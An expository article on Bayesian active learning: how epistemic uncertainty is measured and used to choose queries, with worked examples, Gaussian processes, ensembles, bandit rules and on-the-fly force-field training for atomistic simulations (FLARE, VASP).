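# Using Bayesian epistemic uncertainty to choose what data a learner gathers next

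## What a learner does not know and how that is measured

In active learning, a machine learning algorithm chooses its own training data. This suits problems with many possible questions whose answers take a lot of time or money to obtain, such as when a specialist has to label each image, a computer has to run a long simulation, or a robot has to make each movement and record the result. In *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996) had in mind industrial settings where a single training point may take days to gather and cost thousands of dollars. A Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over the models that might be right, uses it to calculate how uncertain each possible answer is, and requests the data that should narrow the distribution most.

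The learner first fits a model to the data it has. It then scores every candidate query with an acquisition function, a formula that rates how useful the outcome would be, and gathers the outcome of the highest-scoring query. It adds the new record to the training set, refits the model and repeats the process until the money or time runs out. The candidates often form a pool, a large fixed set of unlabelled examples whose labels the learner can request. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, treat this procedure as an application of Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing experiments, in which the experiment is the input to label.

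Most acquisition functions evaluate only the next query. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) point out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that finding the best complete set of queries is NP-hard in general, so exact search is practical only for small problems. Learners therefore choose the best single query at each step, a greedy policy that is provably near-optimal for some models.

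### Posterior, prediction and entropy

Write $\theta$ for the unknown parameters of a model and $D$ for the data so far. Before any data arrive, a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ expresses which parameter values are plausible. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the probability that each value gives to the observed data, and the result is the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

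To forecast the outcome $y$ at an input $x$, a Bayesian learner averages the forecasts of all parameter values, each weighted by its posterior probability. This average is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

Ordinary training picks one parameter value and discards the rest. This is often good enough for prediction, but it loses information about how much the plausible models differ, which is what matters for choosing data.

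Entropy puts a number on the spread of a distribution. For an outcome with finitely many values it is

$$H[y] = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y),$$

in units of bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum. The resulting value can be negative, so it means little by itself, but a difference between two such entropies still measures how much one distribution is narrower than another.

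The mutual information between $y$ and $\theta$ is the average amount by which learning $y$ reduces the entropy of $\theta$. It also equals the average amount by which learning $\theta$ reduces the entropy of $y$. When $y$ is the outcome of a query not yet made, mutual information is also called expected information gain.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome that would remain even if the learner knew the right model, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. Someone who knows that a coin is fair forecasts 50% heads, and seeing more tosses would not improve the forecast, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the coin instead came from a box in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, the forecast would still be 50%, but the uncertainty would be epistemic, because a single toss would reveal the result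 of every later one.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to risk analysis and reliability engineering, from which it passed into machine learning in the 2010s. The distinction is usually stated as follows: more data removes epistemic uncertainty but leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes equating epistemic uncertainty with reducible uncertainty. The boundary also depends on what the learner observes. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of measuring additional features. Two patients who look identical on one blood test may differ on another, and once the second test is added to the inputs, some of what counted as noise becomes learnable.

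A learner sees only its own predictive distribution, in which the two sources are mixed. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out two ways to pull them apart. One uses entropy:

$$\underbrace{H[y \mid x, D]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

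Here $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is an average over the posterior. The aleatoric term is how uncertain the outcome would be if a given model were right, averaged over the posterior. The rest of the total uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and it equals the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes this mutual information as a measure of how much the predictions would change if the correct parameters were known.

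The other decomposition uses variance, and rests on a standard identity, the law of total variance:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x, D]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x, \theta]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

When uncertainty is measured by variance, the epistemic term is the spread of the models' average predictions. For a yes-or-no label to which a model gives probability $p$, the variance within that model is $p(1-p)$, and the epistemic term is the variance of $p$ across models. The parts add up to the total when the forecast is averaged over the models, but they may not if a learner uses the forecast of one best-fit network instead. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) acknowledges this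 gap between theory and practice.

The choice of measure depends on how one scores errors. According to Paplhám and colleagues, mutual information is the extra loss that a Bayesian forecaster should expect, compared with someone who knows the true model, when the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The variance term is the same expected excess under squared error. Entropy suits class labels and can distinguish forecasts that have the same mean but different shapes. Variance takes less computation and is expressed in the squared units of the measurement.

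### A worked example

In this example, two models are equally likely given the data so far, and each gives a probability that the label is "yes" at three inputs. At input A both models give 0.5. At input B one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. At input C one gives 1.0 and the other 0.5.

| Input | Model predictions | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
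|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.0000 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.2500 | 0.0900 | 0.1600 |
| C | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.1875 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 |

The two models' average forecast is 0.5 at both A and B, so the total entropy is 1 bit at each point, and a learner that used only the total could not tell the points apart. At A, both models predict 0.5, so a label gives no information about which model is right. At B, one model predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9. Each of these forecasts has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and a label gives, on average, the remaining 0.531 bits of information about which model is right.

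We can check this by working through the update. If the label at B is "yes", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the model that predicted 0.9 from one half to 0.9. The entropy over the two models falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a drop of 0.531. A "no" raises the other model's probability to 0.9 instead, and the entropy drops by the same amount. A second label at the same input would reduce the entropy by only about 0.211 bits on average, because the first label has already removed much of the uncertainty.

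Total entropy can mislead a learner. Input C has lower total entropy than A, so a learner that always requests the label with the most uncertain forecast would request the worthless label at A before the one at C. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations of this problem in practice, in which selection by total entropy kept choosing points near the boundary between two classes, or in regions of noisy labels, where the model may already be as good as it can get.

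Their paper also explains why learners compute the gain from the forecasts of $y$, as in the table, when the aim is to learn about $\theta$. Computing it directly in terms of $\theta$ would require a hypothetical posterior for every candidate and every possible answer, and the entropy of each one, in a space that may have millions of dimensions. Because mutual information is symmetric, the learner can compute the same number from the current posterior alone, using entropies of the label, which take one line of arithmetic for a yes-or-no question. Houlsby and colleagues named the resulting score Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It is high where the averaged forecast is uncertain but the individual models are confident, which can only happen if their forecasts contradict one another.

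Depeweg and colleagues tested the separation of epistemic uncertainty from noise on a curve whose noise varied along its length. They drew 750 points, most of them clustered at the two ends and in the middle. The epistemic part of the entropy was high where data were sparse, as it should be, but the total entropy was not a usable guide to those regions. When a network chose new points for 150 rounds, selection by the epistemic part reached an average log-likelihood on fresh data of −1.79, against −1.92 for selection by the total (higher is better). On a second curve, where the two quantities rose together, selection by the epistemic part scored −2.04 and selection by the total −2.06. The decomposition therefore helps when the noise is uneven, though the total may do as well when it is not.

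### Lindley, MacKay and Cohn

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley introduced the idea of rating an experiment by its expected information gain in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He applied entropy, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, to a prior over parameters, and intended the measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Statisticians have since used it for tasks including constructing priors and designing experiments, according to Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*.

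David MacKay applied the idea to choosing training data for neural networks. His 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* derives three criteria, each for a different thing the learner might want information about. All three assume that the right model is among those under consideration, which MacKay thought might prove their main weakness. If all the candidate models are wrong in the same way, their predictions can agree, making the computed epistemic uncertainty low where the error is large.

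Cohn and colleagues worked with variance instead of entropy. A learner's expected squared error has three parts: noise in the outcome; squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over all the training sets the learner might have received; and variance, the scatter of its predictions across those training sets. Since the choice of data doesn't affect the noise, and they assumed the bias was negligible, they selected the query that should leave the smallest average variance across the whole range of inputs. This differs from querying where the variance is highest, because a remote point may be very uncertain but have almost no bearing on predictions elsewhere.

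In the test, the learner had to predict the tip position of a simulated two-joint robot arm from its joint angles. At each step it compared 64 random candidate queries by their effect on 64 reference points. With a model built from 60 overlapping Gaussian distributions, the squared error was consistently about a third of that from random sampling. The assumption about bias is a restriction, as stated in the paper, because reducing variance makes a model more consistently wrong if it cannot represent the true function.

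Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, proved that choosing queries by information gain is, in the long run, never less efficient than random sampling and usually more efficient. Here, efficiency means how tightly the posterior concentrates around the truth. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the prior not rule out the true parameters and that the likelihood vary smoothly. The size of the advantage depends on how sharply outcomes respond to the query. In Paninski's limiting case, the learner is looking for a hidden threshold on a line, and each query reveals without error whether a point lies above it. Selection by information gain halves the remaining interval with each query, so twenty queries shrink it about a millionfold. Twenty random queries would typically leave an interval about a tenth of the original.

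### Gaussian processes

For most models the posterior cannot be computed exactly and has to be approximated. The main exception in common use is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Each variable is the unknown value $f(x)$ of the function at one input $x$.

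A kernel $k(x, x')$ states how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x - x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance one must travel before the function can change much. In the sensor data that Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, used as an example, 46 thermometers in one building gave readings that were highly correlated between nearby locations. A kernel turns that fact into a rule for how much one reading says about the next room.

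Suppose the learner has observed noisy values $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$ at $n$ inputs, where each $\varepsilon_i$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the column of kernel values between them and a new input $x$, and $\mathbf{y}$ the column of observations. If the prior mean is zero, the posterior at $x$ is Gaussian with mean and variance

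$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(K + \sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x, x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(K + \sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The posterior variance is the prior variance, $k(x,x)$, minus an amount that depends on how closely $x$ is related to the inputs already observed. This variance is purely epistemic because it measures uncertainty about the function and excludes the noise in the next measurement.

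The information gain from one more observation follows in three steps. Seen from the present, the new measurement $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2(x) + \sigma_n^2$, because uncertainty about the function and noise add. If the function were known, only the noise would remain, with variance $\sigma_n^2$. And a Gaussian with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e v)$. Subtracting the entropy with the function known from the entropy without it gives

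$$I(y; f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\big(2\pi e(\sigma^2(x) + \sigma_n^2)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_n^2\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\sigma_n^2}\right).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the information gain is measured in bits. Suppose the length scale is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the learner has made one observation. At the same input, the posterior variance is now 0.091, and a second measurement would provide 0.47 bits. One unit away, the variance is 0.67 and a measurement would provide 1.47 bits. Three units away, the first observation has almost no influence, so the variance is still almost 1 and a measurement would provide 1.73 bits, as much as the first one did.

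If the noise is equal everywhere, the input with the highest model variance also has the highest information gain, so the learner can rank inputs by variance without computing the logarithm. If the noise differs between inputs, the learner has to rank them by the ratio of model variance to noise variance. For example, an input with model variance 1 and noise variance 1 yields 0.5 bits, whereas one with model variance 0.5 and noise variance 0.1 yields 1.29 bits.

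Srinivas and colleagues point out that the variance depends on the inputs but not on the measured values, so with a fixed kernel a learner could plan all its measurements before making any. They also point out that the greedy policy, which queries the point of highest variance at each step, is guaranteed to collect at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the information that the best possible set of $n$ queries would collect, where $n$ is the number of queries it makes. The guarantee holds because each observation adds less information the more the learner already has.

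All these numbers depend on the kernel. If the true function varies on a finer scale than the length scale $\ell$ allows, the computed variance between observations will be too small, and the learner will skip regions it has not learned. Houlsby and colleagues describe a partial remedy: keep a posterior over the length scale as well, and choose whether to use queries to learn it or just average over it.

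### Ensembles as a substitute for the posterior

Neural networks have no such formulas. MacKay approximated the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights. Cohn and colleagues note that this requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the network has weights for every new example. Other methods fit an independent Gaussian to each weight, or approximate inference with dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. The choice of approximation can change the result. Depeweg and colleagues compared several versions of one fitting method with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling procedure that they treated as the gold standard. One version split the uncertainty much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did, but others, including the popular variational Bayes, did not.

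An ensemble takes a blunter approach. It consists of several models, often five or ten, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and sometimes on different random subsets of the data. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) illustrates the reasoning with a set of classifiers, each trained on its own simulated dataset. Where the data pin the answer down, the classifiers converge on similar predictions; elsewhere, they scatter. A real learner has only one dataset, and random starting points and resampling imitate the missing variety. The members then act as equally weighted draws from the posterior. For $M$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the integrals above become averages:

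$$\text{epistemic} \approx H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m].$$

For a numerical output, the variance of the members' mean predictions serves the same purpose. The two-model example was an ensemble with $M = 2$.

The method is easy to apply to any network, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to $M$. Its estimate of uncertainty is only as good as the variety among the members, which *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) calls ensemble diversity. The training procedure does not ensure that the members spread out as samples from the true posterior would. Networks with the same architecture and data may make the same mistake, and their agreement is then mistaken for low epistemic uncertainty. The information gain also cannot exceed the entropy over the members, so an ensemble of five can register at most $\log_2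 5$, or 2.32 bits. This limit matters less for ranking candidates than for measuring ignorance, since the acquisition function only needs to put the queries in the right order.

### States, actions and policies

In supervised learning, a query has no consequences beyond the resources it uses. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting in an environment, is harder because each action can also affect what happens next. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action, such as applying a torque, and the environment moves to a new state, usually with a reward that measures how good the result was. A transition is a record of the state, the action and the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The agent aims to find a policy that collects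 as much reward as possible.

Many agents also learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. This is an ordinary prediction problem with transitions as the training examples, so the earlier discussion of posteriors and ensembles applies here too. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on a simulated system called the wet-chicken, in which an agent moves about a square five units wide under complicated noise. Crossing the upper edge sends the agent back to the bottom, while at the lower edge it bounces. They trained a network on 7,500 transitions from random actions. The data were scarcest in the bottom right corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in the top right, where the abrupt return makes the motion harder to learn. A rule that favored the least-visited states would have wrongly sent the agent to the bottom right. In the same active-learning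 test as before, over 150 rounds, selection by epistemic uncertainty ended with a log-likelihood of 1.18, against 0.57 for total uncertainty, though both figures come from five repetitions of a toy problem.

The learner in that experiment could sample any state. A physical robot has to travel to a state before it can learn what happens there, and travelling uses up steps. Often the agent also has to perform well while it learns, which Cohn and colleagues single out as typical of control. Exploring then takes up steps that the agent could have used to follow the best policy found so far.

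### Three ways to turn uncertainty into a choice

If knowledge is the only goal, the learner can maximise expected information gain. The rule still leaves open what the information should be about. Huang and colleagues write it for an arbitrary quantity of interest $\psi$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\psi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,H[\psi \mid D] - H[\psi \mid D, x, y]\,\big].$$

Setting $\psi$ to the model parameters gives the mutual information of the earlier sections. The ranking of queries changes if $\psi$ is instead a particular prediction or the location of a maximum. A learner that needs only the maximum would waste effort learning the rest of the function.

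The upper confidence bound mixes knowledge with profit. It selects the input with the largest value of

$$\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

the estimated value plus a multiple of its uncertainty. An input can score well because the learner expects a high value there or because it knows little about it. If the optimism was misplaced, the measurement exposes that and the bound falls. The multiplier governs the balance. In the version for which Srinivas and colleagues proved their main theorem, it rises slowly with time: with 46 options and a permitted failure probability of 10%, it would start at 3.6 standard deviations and reach 5.4 by the fiftieth round.

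Thompson sampling uses randomness to balance exploration and exploitation. The learner draws one model from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. It therefore chooses each option with the probability that the posterior gives to that option being the best. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) describes the version for Gaussian processes, in which each new input is a draw from the posterior distribution of the location of the maximum. With an ensemble, the learner picks a member at random and takes the action that is best according to that member.

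The rules can choose different settings from the same estimates. Suppose a machine has three settings, P, Q and R, with independent Gaussian estimates of their yields. The means are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the standard deviations are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3, and measurement noise is the same for all three. Maximizing information gain about the yields selects R, because its yield is the most uncertain, even though R is almost certainly poor. The upper confidence bound with a multiplier of 2 selects Q, with a bound of 0.9 compared with 0.8 for P and 0.7 for R. Thompson sampling selects P about four times in five, Q about once in six and R about once in fifty.

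Theory gives little reason to prefer either of the two reward-seeking rules, the upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling. Their performance is usually measured by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. For functions drawn from a known Gaussian process, both rules keep regret over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $\gamma_T$ is the most information that any $T$ observations could yield about the function. With a squared-exponential kernel, $\gamma_T$ grows only as a power of $\log T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

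## Atomic simulations that decide when to run a quantum calculation

Molecular dynamics simulates a material by moving its atoms in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. Each step requires the force on every atom. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for solving the quantum mechanics of the electrons, gives accurate forces but is slow. One calculation on 31 aluminium atoms can take over a minute on a 32-core machine, and simulating a nanosecond takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

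A machine-learned force field predicts forces from the positions of the atoms, often thousands of times faster than density functional theory (DFT), a quantum calculation. It learns from DFT examples and can be badly wrong about arrangements unlike them, such as a crystal that has started to melt. Researchers long chose the examples by hand. *On-the-fly machine learning force field generation* (Jinnouchi, Karsai and Kresse, 2019) reports that this usually took 2,000 to 12,000 structures, selected with considerable trial and error. On-the-fly learning automates the choice. The learned force field supplies the forces for the simulation, and the program runs DFT only when the epistemic uncertainty is too high.

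The simulation produces structures one at a time, and the learner must decide whether to run a quantum calculation on each before it sees the next, so it can't choose the best candidate from a pool. It needs an uncertainty threshold instead, which means the size of the uncertainty estimate matters as well as the order in which it ranks structures.

### The FLARE algorithm

Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, built their program FLARE on a Gaussian process. The model treats the energy of an atom as a sum of contributions from the pairs and triplets it forms with neighbours inside a cutoff distance. The kernel compares the distances within these small clusters, so atoms with similar surroundings get similar predictions. Forces are derivatives of the energy, and the Gaussian process formulas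 give each force component a mean and a variance. The program then works as follows:

1. FLARE runs DFT on the starting structure and fits the Gaussian process to the forces on some of its atoms.
2. The Gaussian process predicts every force in the current structure, with an epistemic standard deviation $\sigma_{i\alpha}$ for component $\alpha$ of the force on atom $i$.
3. If all these values are below the threshold, the atoms move under the predicted forces and the program returns to step 2.
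4. If any value exceeds the threshold, FLARE runs DFT, adds the most uncertain atomic surroundings to the training set, refits the model and its settings, and resumes the simulation.

The threshold is a multiple of the noise level, $\sigma_{\text{thresh}} = c\,\sigma_n$, with $c$ equal to 1 in most runs and 2 in some. Under the Gaussian process formula for information gain, $c = 1$ means running DFT whenever some force would yield more than 0.5 bits of information, and $c = 2$ raises this threshold to 1.16 bits.

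The noise term $\sigma_n$ covers what the model cannot represent, namely the influence of atoms beyond the cutoff and any interaction among more than three atoms. This is an unusual meaning of "noise", since repeating a DFT calculation gives practically the same forces. A more detailed model could learn part of this noise. FLARE sets $\sigma_n$ to the value that makes the observed forces most probable after averaging over all the functions the prior allows.

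Vandermause and colleagues tested the noise and epistemic uncertainty separately on 32 aluminium atoms. As they varied the cutoff, the fitted noise closely tracked the actual error on a new structure. They then applied a model trained on atoms displaced by up to 5% of the crystal spacing to displacements of up to 50%. The epistemic uncertainty passed the noise level once the displacements exceeded 5%, which is where a threshold should act. Beyond 20% it almost stopped rising, although the error kept growing. The estimate cannot exceed the prior variance, and a prior fitted to small forces makes that limit too low for large ones. A rule that only checks whether the uncertainty has crossed a threshold can still work, but the estimate is a poor guide to the size of the error far from the data.

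### What FLARE needed and how accurate it was

In the first full run, the aluminium started as a cold crystal and melted halfway through a simulation of 10 picoseconds (10,000 femtoseconds). FLARE ran DFT often during the first 30 steps, rarely after that, and often again just after the aluminium melted. It made fewer than 100 DFT calculations, about one every hundred steps if each step lasts one femtosecond. The fitted noise rose sharply in the liquid, where forces are larger and more varied, and the threshold rose with it. As a result, the liquid needed about as many calculations as the solid, but its forces were held to a looser standard of accuracy.

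A second aluminium simulation tracked a vacancy, the empty site left by a missing atom, as it moved through the crystal over one nanosecond. FLARE needed no DFT calculations after the first 400 picoseconds. The simulation took 68.8 hours. Running DFT at every step would have taken more than two years, over 300 times as long.

Silver iodide was a harder test, because above 420 K its silver ions move through the crystal almost as freely as in a liquid. FLARE learned a force field from 39 DFT calculations on 48 atoms each. Vandermause and colleagues converted the force field into a fast lookup table and used it to simulate 10,976 atoms at ten temperatures. Silver movement increased sharply between 400 and 450 K, as it does in experiments.

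They also ran FLARE on five other materials and compared its forces with DFT forces at ten moments of a fresh simulation. In the table, a "large force" is the 95th percentile of the forces present, and errors are root mean squared errors in electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.

| Material | Threshold | Surroundings added per calculation | DFT calculations | Force error (eV/Å) | Error relative to a large force |
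|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | $\sigma_n$ | 1 | 107 | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Silicon | $\sigma_n$ | 5 | 133 | 0.077 | 5.0% |
| Aluminium oxide | $\sigma_n$ | 30 | 16 | 0.14 | 7.6% |
| Nickel titanium | $2\sigma_n$ | 10 | 18 | 0.10 | 10.4% |
| Boron nitride | $\sigma_n$ | 1 | 237 | 0.092 | 2.9% |

The number of calculations depends on the user's settings as well as the material. Aluminium oxide needed only 16, partly because each calculation added the surroundings of 30 atoms to the training set. The learned force field drove the simulations that produced the test structures, so the errors apply to the atomic configurations those simulations reached.

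None of these runs was compared with a control that used randomly chosen data. Vandermause and colleagues made that comparison on a five-metal alloy, choosing 20 atomic environments from each of 39 structures either at random or by highest uncertainty. Choosing by uncertainty gave lower errors throughout. On 149 further structures, the resulting force field had an error of 0.466 eV/Å, compared with 0.410 and 0.576 eV/Å for two neural networks trained on 400 structures.

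Later users have changed FLARE's settings. *Stability, mechanisms and kinetics of emergence of Au surface reconstructions* (2023), which applied it to gold surfaces, used a threshold of 0.01 in most runs and stopped refitting the kernel and noise settings after the twentieth DFT calculation. Stopping the refitting saves computation but loses some of the adaptation that helped with the melting aluminium.

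### A threshold that sets itself

Jinnouchi, Karsai and Kresse built a similar learner into VASP, a DFT program. Their model predicts energy as a weighted sum of similarities between each atom's surroundings and a stored set of reference surroundings. The weights have a Gaussian posterior with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a predicted quantity whose similarity terms form the vector $\boldsymbol{\phi}$, the predictive variance is

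$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_v^2 + \boldsymbol{\phi}^{\top}\Sigma\,\boldsymbol{\phi},$$

where the first term is noise and the second is epistemic. VASP compares the total with its threshold, whereas FLARE uses the epistemic part alone. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the noise term is the same for every structure until the next refit, and the way VASP sets the threshold allows for it.

Just after each refit, the program records the largest force uncertainty in the next structure. That structure hardly differs from the one the model was just trained on, so this value is roughly the lowest uncertainty the model can currently reach. The threshold is the average of the last ten of these values, updated only when they are reasonably consistent. It starts at zero, so the program runs DFT calculations at the outset. The program also waits at least ten steps between calculations, because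 neighbouring steps are nearly identical. It usually refits the model only after five new calculations.

Jinnouchi and colleagues applied the method to aluminium, silicon, germanium, tin and magnesium oxide, each as a solid, as a liquid and with solid and liquid in contact. The learner skipped more than 99% of the DFT calculations and typically kept fewer than 500 structures. Its average absolute errors were 5.5 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom in energy and 0.07 eV/Å in force.

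Choosing better structures cannot remove errors in the DFT calculations that label them. With one common version of DFT, the force field gave silicon a melting point of 1,409 K. A correction using further DFT calculations raised this to 1,450 K, close to the 1,449 K found in an earlier DFT study. The experimental value is 1,685 K, and the remaining gap comes from the version of DFT used.

*Phase transitions of hybrid perovskites* (Jinnouchi, Lahnsteiner and colleagues, 2019) applied the same approach to a solar-cell material in which small molecules turn slowly inside a cage of lead and iodine. The program skipped 99% of the quantum calculations, and those it ran tended to follow a rearrangement of the cage or the molecules. The errors were 2.6 meV per atom in energy and 0.07 eV/Å in force. The simulated crystal changed phase at about 215 K and 353 K, compared with 160 K and 330 K in experiments.

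### Neural networks as force fields

A Gaussian process becomes slow to fit beyond roughly a thousand training points, and neural networks now reach higher accuracy. One solution is to collect structures with a Bayesian learner, then train a neural network on them for the large simulations. *Phase Stability and Transformations in Lead Mixed Halide Perovskites* (2025) did this, running VASP's Bayesian learner 20 times for each material.

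Another is to give the network itself a posterior. Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann (2025), in *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials*, start from a foundation model, a network that has already learned from a large database of materials or molecules. Their prior is a narrow Gaussian centred on its weights, which expresses the belief that the weights are nearly right for the new material. After each DFT calculation they sample eight networks from the posterior and measure their disagreement. The user sets a tolerable energy error $K$, and the program runs DFT when

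$$P(|\text{error}| > K) > 0.05.$$

Turning disagreement into a probability requires calibration, a rescaling that makes predicted errors match observed ones. If the scale is ever set too low, predicted errors stay below the threshold, so the program stops running DFT and never gets the data that would reveal the mistake. Rensmeyer and colleagues therefore start with a scale that is deliberately too high and lower it as evidence accumulates. In a simulation of protons moving through calcium zirconium sulfide, the actual error was about twice the raw disagreement, so relying on the raw disagreement would have understated the error.

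For an ethanol molecule with a tolerance of 0.5 kcal/mol, the program made 65 DFT calculations in 10 picoseconds of simulated time. On 150 structures drawn at random from the run, the error was 0.142 kcal/mol, compared with 0.958 for the original foundation model, and only one structure exceeded the tolerance. One type of change in the molecule's shape accounted for 5% of the first 3 picoseconds but 16% of the calculations. In the proton simulation, lowering the tolerance from 15 kcal/mol to 5 increased the number of calculations from 31 to 285. In a third material, lanthanum manganese oxide, 3.2% of 1,800 checked structures exceeded the tolerance, including some on which the networks had agreed closely.

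How well such networks detect unfamiliar structures depends heavily on the approximation to the posterior. In *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, Willow, Park and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds on liquid boron nitride and tested whether their uncertainty could separate liquid from solid. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an ensemble of ten networks and a variational method that fits a Gaussian over the weights both scored 1.00, while a single network that predicted its own error scored 0.54. All the methods, including the two that scored 1.00, had trouble with calibration on the solid's energies. A correction applied afterwards fixed the ensemble's calibration but did not improve the single network's.

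Willow and colleagues also measured how much data their method saved. They began with 500 structures of a drug-like molecule at 300 K and added structures from simulations at 600 and 1,200 K. Ten additions selected by expected information gain cut the force error at 1,200 K to 85.2 meV/Å, compared with 102.4 meV/Å for ten random additions. Overall, selection by information gain needed about half as many additions as random selection to reach a similar error, though its advantage at 600 K had disappeared by 200 additions. Selection by total uncertainty did almost as well in most comparisons, which is plausible given how little real noise the labels contain.

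In *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026) find across more than seventy studies that active learning often cuts the DFT calculations needed for a single-material force field to about a tenth of the usual number. Many of these savings are relative to undirected DFT simulation, which is a weaker baseline than a well-chosen random sample, and they cite at least one case in which random sampling won. Fine-tuning a foundation model is an alternative to careful data selection, and *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) compared the two on silicon. By Chepkasov and colleagues' account, networks trained from scratch had an energy error of 10.6 meV per atom with random data and 8.3 with data chosen by ensemble uncertainty, while fine-tuning a foundation model brought it to 3.9. Rensmeyer and colleagues combine the two approaches.

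### Structures the simulation never reaches

A threshold rule can select only from the structures that the simulation visits. Many important events, such as a proton hopping between two sites, are so rare that a simulation of practical length may contain none. Worse, an error in the force field can keep the simulation away from the structures that would reveal the error. Chepkasov and colleagues describe work by Kang and colleagues on 112 materials for which neural force fields had very small test errors. About 9% still behaved wrongly in rare events. In copper iodide, the model lacked a low-energy state that the real crystal enters spontaneously, so a simulation using that model would not tend to settle there.

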